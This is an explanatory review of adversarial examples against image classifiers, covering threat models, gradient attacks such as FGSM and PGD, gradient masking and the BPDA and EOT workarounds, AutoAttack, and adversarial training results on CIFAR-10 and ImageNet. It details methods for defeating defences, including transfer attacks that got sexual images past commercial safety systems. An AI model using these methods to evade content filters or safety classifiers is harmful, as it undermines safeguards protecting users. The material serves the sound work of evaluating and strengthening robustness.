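# Adversarial training, diffusion purification and certified robustness as defences against adversarial examples

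## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence against it tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input is usually a photograph that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, labels correctly. An attacker changes the colour values of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. The standard example is an altered photograph of a panda that a neural network labels as a gibbon.

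Research groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio published attacks of this kind in 2013. Thousands of papers on attacks and defences have followed, but progress on defences has been slow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) still calls the robustness of vision models a "largely unsolved" problem. How much this matters depends on what the classifier is used for. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that a malware detector loses its purpose if small edits can get a malicious file past it and the file still works.

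### What the attacker may change and know

The perturbation, δ, is the altered input minus the original. If x is the original image, represented as a list of numbers, the attacker submits x + δ. A large enough δ can turn any image into any other, so a claim about a defence means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. The largest perturbation size that the threat model allows is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon).

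Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value in the image, but only slightly. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on a small patch.

Researchers mainly test defences on two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as truck and airplane. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended models, adopted the budgets that had become customary: 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for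 ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models receive these values rescaled to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of its range.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. The main merits of both budgets are that they make results comparable and are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to such small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. An attacker outside the laboratory can also rotate a picture,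 recolour it or put a sticker on the object.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes the attacker is allowed to make. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence, including the weights (the numbers learned in training). If the defence uses randomness, the attacker knows how it draws its random numbers but not which ones it will draw. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, which may be a score for each class or just the final label. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

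Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might expect, so white-box tests are less generous to the attacker than they may look. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools others. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on publicly available image models, then sent the altered images to commercial systems whose weights they had not seen. In hundreds of attempts to make those systems misidentify people or pass sexual images as harmless, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

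The literature commonly uses three measures of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the result. Ideally, researchers would measure the share of inputs on which no allowed perturbation causes an error, but computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks and infeasible in practice for large ones. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate of this share, because an attack may miss some adversarial examples, and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

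Robust accuracy measured with one attack can overestimate a network's true robustness. A well-known CIFAR-10 network by Aleksander Mądry's group has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, and the group measured a robust accuracy of 47.04% using its own attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later reported 44.04% for the same network under a stronger attack. This correction of three percentage points is small by the standards of the field.

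### Why tiny changes add up

It is odd, on the face of it, that a change of 3% or less in each pixel value should matter at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation shifts this score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker gets the largest shift by changing every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so that δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). All the terms then have the same sign, and the total shift is ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

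A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If a linear classifier gives each input a weight of size 0.01 and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, changing one input shifts the score by at most about 0.0003. Changing every input so that all the shifts have the same sign moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the classifier decides by whether the score is above or below zero, every image with a score between 0 and 0.96 is open to attack. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel. With random signs, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

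By this formula, the score can change more for larger images, because they have more inputs and the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation does not grow with that number. A 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 inputs. With the same weights and half the budget, the score would move by more than 23.

It is less clear whether this carries over to deep neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. As evidence, they showed that an attack based on this linear view fools the networks with little computation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise by working out where a network's behaviour switches from one linear piece to another. It found that ordinary images and their adversarial versions lie on different pieces, with more switches along the attack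 direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the strong claim that the network is linear around each image. The arithmetic for linear classifiers still holds, and the attack still works, since an attacker needs only a direction in which many small effects mostly add up.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights that gives the best direction, so the attacker uses the loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is high when a model with weights θ does badly on input x with correct label y. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in training, computes it in one pass.

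The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full-sized step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM is the best possible attack on a two-class linear classifier, but only an approximation of the best attack on a deep network. It can still cause many errors in deep networks. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

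Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step reads:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to the allowed range. For example, if the budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale and a run of steps moves a pixel from 100 to 110, the projection sets it back to 108. Attackers usually begin from a random point within the budget and repeat the procedure from several such points. Carlini and Wagner developed a different style of attack, which minimises the size of δ together with a penalty for a still-correct answer, to find the smallest perturbation that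 changes the label.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the worst possible perturbation by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated, more damaging perturbations that such attacks would not find. The conjecture was about the networks they had studied, and people soon built defences that produced networks on which PGD fails even though adversarial examples are plentiful.

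### How defences came to look stronger than they were

A defence works only if it withstands every attack within the threat model, so one successful attack is enough to show that it is broken. A list of failed attacks cannot show that it works, because those attacks may have used too few steps, the wrong step size, or a loss ill-suited to the network. Much of the field's history consists of researchers finding out which of these problems had made earlier attacks fail.

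Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that the defence had seemed strong because distillation made the network's raw class scores (logits) very large. The network's last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. If the correct class leads by 10, the softmax gives the nearest rival a probability of about 0.00005, which is small but leaves a usable gradient. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the lead becomes 1,000. The network's decisions stay the same, but the rival's probability is now so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient becomes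 zero too. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores again and made two minor changes to a standard attack, which then made the distilled network give an answer of the attacker's choosing on 96.4% of MNIST images.

This is gradient masking: a defence gives attackers useless gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such methods and evaded every one. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One method retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of the adversarial examples made without knowledge of the defence. Attacks that targeted the retrained network succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose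 only from 2.05 to 2.26. The lasting lesson was that a defence has to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence.

By the following year, most defence papers at least claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that made this claim without proof, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

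Some of the seven contained a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is zero. The remedy was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, with the awkward step in place, and substitutes a smooth stand-in for that step only when computing gradients backwards. If the step is a preprocessor g that returns roughly the image it received, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that g does nothing:

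∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the point g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but this hardly matters over many steps. Using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes works far less well or fails, because the attacker is then optimising against a different model from the one deployed. BPDA reduced the robust accuracy of thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 from a reported 50% to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). A version that added adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

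BPDA also reduced PixelDefend's robust accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. PixelDefend, a precursor of diffusion purification, used a generative model to move a suspicious image back towards natural-looking ones before classification.

Randomised defences hid their gradients in another way. One resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classification, so a perturbation computed for one draw might fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

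∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · (∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x)))

where t₁ to tₖ are random samples of the transformation. The defenders had dismissed an attack over so many possible transformations as computationally impossible. EOT took the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking that a reader can look for without writing a new attack. These include a one-step attack beating a many-step one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and random guessing finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. A larger perturbation budget should also raise the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%, since the attacker can then submit a picture of something else. The original thermometer encoding paper had reported one of these signs. Adversarial images built on a different network reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while the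 white-box attack, which should be stronger, left it at 80%.

Two of the nine ICLR defences showed no masking. One was the adversarial training of Mądry's group, and none of the attacks that Athalye and colleagues tried invalidated its reported figures. The other was a closely related method whose paper claimed much less robustness.

### AutoAttack and the limits of a standard test

Bespoke attacks take skill and time, and a field that publishes defences by the hundred needs something it can run on all of them. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. They traced many inflated results to two ordinary features of PGD, the fixed step size and the usual training loss (cross-entropy), which fades away when a network is very confident. AutoAttack runs four attacks with all settings fixed in advance:

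- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising, and if not halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class.
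- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, keeps those that help, and never uses a gradient.

The new loss is a direct answer to the trick of large scores. In its basic form it is

−(z_y − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_rival the highest score among the others, and z_first and z_third the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom alike, so the loss stays the same. The choice of loss can decide the whole result. One CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

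An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 non-randomised models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The result for the remaining model differed from the reported figure by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that needed much more computation.

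RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the leaderboard the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its current standard tool. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components, or run an optimisation loop for each input, because no fixed test has proved reliable on them. Diffusion purification and randomised smoothing, the main method for certifying large networks, both add random noise, so they are excluded and need to be evaluated separately.

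Even for models that qualify, AutoAttack gives only another upper estimate of robust accuracy. For example, the k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. This deliberately spoils gradients by making the output jump about erratically as the image changes. Its makers reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 model, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square Attack did better than any of the gradient-based attacks, which is a classic symptom of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times and reached 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

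Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked another network with the same defence, whose claimed accuracy under attack was 50.0%. They smoothed out the jumps in its gradients by averaging them over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, which reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. The defence was one of thirteen in their study, all from leading conferences. Nearly all had already been tested against attacks that their designers called adaptive, but all thirteen were much less robust than claimed. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what would break their own.

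One of the thirteen defences shows how easily that happens. It added noise to each image and rejected the image if the class scores changed too much, because adversarial examples were thought to be fragile. Its makers tested it against PGD with EOT, the standard way to attack a randomised defence, and reported a detection rate of 71.4%. But PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence, which the detector could recognise. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary picture of another class. Using EOT with this objective, they reduced the detection rate to zero.

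Tramèr and colleagues used known tools throughout. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but that was before AI agents could write attacks. Gradient masking also remains a problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites 2025 work that found it in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, under certain training settings. It is therefore sensible to ask first who attacked a defence and how hard they tried, because its robust accuracy figure is only about as reliable as that effort.

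The defences in wide use today belong to three families. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Diffusion purification adds noise to each input, then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. A diffusion model is a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic images. Certified robustness provides a proof that no perturbation below a given size, called the certified radius, can change the prediction.

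## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it give?

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples built against itself. Goodfellow and colleagues built these examples with one-step attacks in 2014. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead in 2017, and most later work builds on their version.

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but still far from fully robust. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The top entry in April 2026, an adversarially trained network, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A white-box attacker can therefore still fool the best listed network on about one in five of the images it normally classifies correctly.

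### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the network to reduce the inner maximum, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it. For the cross-entropy loss, small enough means below about 0.69, since the network then gives the correct class a probability of more than one half. In practice, this does not prove robustness, because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. A low loss on the training images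 also does not ensure a low loss on new ones.

The training loop approximates the maximum with PGD:

1. Draw a batch of training images, typically one or two thousand.
2. Move each image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take about ten PGD steps on each image. With a budget of 8/255, the usual step size is 2/255.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and update the weights to lower it.
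5. Discard the attacked images and repeat with the next batch.

Each round of training needs new attacks because the old ones were built against weights that have since changed. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps and a single random start per image, since each image gets a new start the next time it comes up. Step 3 needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so the loop cannot be applied directly to decision trees, which have no such gradient.

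Most of the computation goes into the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. A rough count gives a similar figure. If a forward pass through the network takes one unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes about three, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the signals inside the network and the weights. An attack step can skip the gradients for the weights, so it takes about two. Ten attack steps and a final update on both the clean and the attacked images use 26 units, almost nine times as much as an ordinary step.

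### Why train on the attacked image?

Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed training data, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights and may change after the update. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, explains why this can work. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed.

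A toy case with one weight θ, a single-number perturbation δ and loss θδ − δ²/2 shows the reason. When θ is 3, the attacker's best choice is δ = 3, which gives a loss of 4.5. If θ rises to 3.1 and the attacker stays at δ = 3, the loss becomes 4.8. If the attacker moves to the new best choice, δ = 3.1, the loss becomes 4.805. Almost all of the increase comes from the weight, because near a peak a small change in δ barely changes the loss. The remaining 0.005 shrinks with the square of the weight change, so it does not affect the gradient.

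The argument depends on the attacker having found the perturbation δ that maximises the loss. In this example, the loss at δ = 1 changes with θ at a rate of 1, whereas the worst-case loss changes at a rate of 3.

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on experiments instead. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and the trained networks resisted attacks other than the one used to train them. Their CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Their MNIST network, tested with a much larger budget of 0.3, classified 89.3% of images correctly under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

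### When the inner attack is weak

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so a one-step attack such as FGSM makes training much faster. By the same rough count, it would take less than twice the computation of ordinary training. But it often fails to make networks robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on clean images. FGSM was adequate with small budgets, because the loss is then close enough to linear for one step to land near where PGD would.

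Later researchers found that the failure can be sudden, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, accuracy under PGD may rise for many passes through the data and then drop to almost zero, often within a single pass, while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

This happens because FGSM tests only one point, at the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.2 at the clean image, 3 halfway out and 0.1 at the edge. FGSM steps over the high-loss region and finds a loss of only 0.1, so training leaves the region uncorrected. PGD takes smaller steps and finds it immediately. Training on FGSM examples can create this shape because it lowers the loss at the edge without constraining the loss in between. This is another case of gradient masking, but here it is an unintended result of training.

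*Fast is Better than Free* (2020) showed that one-step training can work if the attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes a step slightly longer than the budget. The method also periodically checks accuracy under PGD on a few images and stops training if that accuracy collapses. Another remedy, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), adds a penalty when the gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point differ in direction, which keeps the loss close to linear within the budget.

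These remedies recover most of the robustness that the shortcut loses. RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93% for the two methods, both with a small 18-layer network. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, 2026) measured 44.28% for a similar network trained with ten-step PGD. The highest-scoring networks are still trained with about ten steps.

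### TRADES

Mądry's objective trains only on attacked images. TRADES, which a separate group introduced in 2019, divides the loss into a part for accuracy and a part for stability:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the class probabilities that the network gives for an image x. The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The attacker chooses δ to make this divergence as large as possible. The weight β sets how much a change in the network's output matters relative to an error on the clean image.

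For example, suppose a network gives a photograph of a truck a 0.9 probability of being a truck, and an attack lowers this to 0.6, with the remaining probability on one other class in both cases. The network classifies the image correctly both times, but TRADES still penalises the change. The clean term is about 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.23, so the total loss is about 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.24 with β = 5. With β = 5, the weighted divergence makes up more than nine-tenths of the loss.

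A higher β should therefore make a network more stable but somewhat lower its clean accuracy. How much more stable depends on the network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied β for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. Raising β from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy barely changed, peaking at 71.31% with β = 3 and ending at 70.69% with β = 6. Earlier work had found β = 5 to be best for WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks that long dominated this field.

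Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified borderline training images, which the network classified correctly but which a perturbation of less than a tenth of the budget could cause it to misclassify. When they weakened or removed the attack on these images during training, robust accuracy stayed about the same, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method gives the borderline images a smaller, fixed perturbation and adds a term to the training loss that encourages the network's output to change smoothly between attacked versions of the same image.

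The second term of TRADES does not need labels, so a network can learn stability from unlabelled images. Researchers soon began to train networks this way.

### Robust overfitting

Running adversarial training for too long also tends to reduce robustness on new images, a problem called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on these images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off long after the network fits its training data perfectly. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and occurs even though PGD still produces strong attacks.

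*Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) documented the effect and proposed the simplest remedy, early stopping. The trainer sets some images aside, measures robust accuracy on them after each pass through the training data, and keeps the weights from the best pass. This alone matched several more elaborate methods. On RobustBench, PGD training with early stopping has a robust accuracy of 53.42% and TRADES has 53.08%, although the first figure comes from a larger network. Some of the progress researchers had credited to new loss functions may therefore have come from stopping training at a good time.

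Other remedies make the training images harder to memorise or the solution less brittle:

- Label smoothing replaces the label "certainly a truck" with, say, 91% truck and 1% for each of the other nine classes. An attacked truck may look a little like a car, and insisting on certainty encourages the network to memorise it. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, this raised robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%.
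- Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images before each update, which favours solutions that still work when the weights are slightly off. It reached 56.17% without extra data, three points more than TRADES with the same architecture.
- Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights over recent updates and uses the average as the final network. One pair of RobustBench entries differs only in this respect, and averaging raised robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54%.

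More data helped far more than any of these.

### What raised the scores on CIFAR-10

Mądry's network scores 44.04% on the leaderboard, almost 30 percentage points below the top entry of April 2026. Much of the difference comes from the amount of training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network needs many more examples to learn to classify the whole region around each image correctly than to learn the label of the image alone. The RobustBench entries below all use WideResNet-70-16, an architecture with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width.

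| Training data besides CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Additional real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also changed somewhat between entries, so the table is not a controlled experiment. But the first two rows come from the same paper, and extra images alone account for almost nine points there. The last two rows show that image quality matters too, since half as many images from a better diffusion model added another 4.6 points.

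It is a little surprising that synthetic images help, because the diffusion models learned from the same 50,000 training images. A plausible explanation is that they produce endless variations, so the network never sees any one of them often enough to memorise it. Wu and colleagues tested different mixtures of real and synthetic images on a vision transformer. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only real images, 73.56% with only synthetic images, and 73.77% with the best mixture, which was 90% synthetic.

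Larger networks also helped. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that small networks trained against PGD could fail completely and assign every image to the same class, even though they learned well from clean images. Robust classification has to separate whole regions of possible images rather than single points, which takes a more complicated boundary. The 2021 work with 100 million synthetic images shows the effect of size with the data held constant: robust accuracy was 58.50% for an 18-layer network, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. Changes to the architecture mattered less. A redesigned WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 reached 71.07%, 0.38 points more than the standard one.

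The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, combines these techniques at a larger scale. It is a WideResNet-94-16 trained with a ten-step attack, TRADES with β = 5, label smoothing, weight averaging and 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real training image. Training it to classify thumbnail-sized images into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Scaling laws fitted in the same study predict diminishing gains from further growth.

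### MeanSparse and the top of the leaderboard

Some published lists give a higher record. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. MeanSparse is an add-on for a network that has already been through adversarial training. It works on the activations, the signals that pass between layers, and simplifies them channel by channel. For an activation a in a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training data, the output is:

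μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a otherwise

The add-on erases all variation within a band around the mean, and the constant α sets the width of that band. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about what is in the picture, but an attacker can combine many of them to cause a wrong answer. If so, erasing them should hinder the attacker and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

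The trouble is that the output is constant inside the band, so the add-on blocks part of the gradient that an attacker would follow, much as thermometer encoding did. The attacker can again get around this with BPDA, here by ignoring the add-on when computing gradients. RobustBench now includes the results of this adaptive attack, which remove the whole improvement:

| Dataset and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
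|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The last row comes from RobustBench's separate table for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. For ImageNet, some lists still show a MeanSparse model at 62.12%. The tables that Croce and colleagues maintain listed it at 58.92% in May 2026, below the 59.56% of the same network without the add-on. Those tables and the leaderboard include six MeanSparse models, and each has lower robust accuracy than the network it modifies. The 75.28% is a real AutoAttack result, but the add-on does not appear to make a network harder to fool.

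In an earlier case, from 2021, another group added a component based on differential equations to a network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The modified network had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples built against the original network reduced this to 64.20% when used on the modified one. An attacker who knows that a defence was added to an existing network can often start by attacking that network.

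### Vision transformers and newer add-ons

Vision transformers did poorly on CIFAR-10 for years because they overfit small datasets. Wu and colleagues overcame this with synthetic images and very long training. They cut each 32 × 32 image into 256 patches of 2 × 2 pixels and trained with ten-step TRADES on a mixture of real and synthetic images. A mid-sized model reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained for 2,000 epochs (passes) and 72.52% when trained for 6,000. A larger model trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images.

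This is higher than any entry on the April 2026 leaderboard, which does not include the model. It is also more credible than the MeanSparse record, because the gain comes from data, size and training time, and the network has no unusual component that might block gradients. But the training takes a lot of computation. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual on CIFAR-10, the larger model trained on 500 million attacked images. At the reported speed, that would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

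Researchers also continue to develop add-ons, such as A3 (Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). A3 inserts a small module near the end of a network to compute a scaling factor s between 0 and 1 for each channel. The network predicts from activations multiplied by 1 − s, which is meant to damp the channels that an attack exploits. During training, the module also produces a deliberately bad version of the activations, multiplied by 1 + s, and a penalty applies whenever the damped version does worse than the amplified one.

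In an 18-layer network trained with ten-step PGD, A3 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. Under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy rose much more, from 49.12% to 58.66%, so A3 probably works in part by making PGD less effective. Two older add-ons in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, improved accuracy under PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack. A3 avoids the hard cut-offs that make some earlier add-ons difficult to differentiate, so its three-point gain under AutoAttack may be real, but the MeanSparse results show why it needs to be tested with an attack designed against it. Even if the gain is real, it is small compared with the gain from more training data. An 18-layer network trained on 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50%.

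On ImageNet, transformers and modern convolutional networks have replaced the older designs. In the tables by Croce and colleagues, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rises from 34.96% for a standard 50-layer network in 2020 to 59.68% for the leading transformer, whose clean accuracy is 78.62%. Some of the gains came from modest changes, such as replacing the first stage of several networks, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few convolutional layers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, this change improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and, even more, to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

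*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports the highest figure, 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, achieved by scaling up to a transformer with one billion weights and one billion training images. To limit computation, most of the training used a light version of the procedure, with an intensive version only at the end. The May 2026 tables do not include this model either.

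## What are the limits of adversarial training?

Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and robustness improves only slowly with more computation. It also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Researchers disagree about the extent to which better methods could remove these limits.

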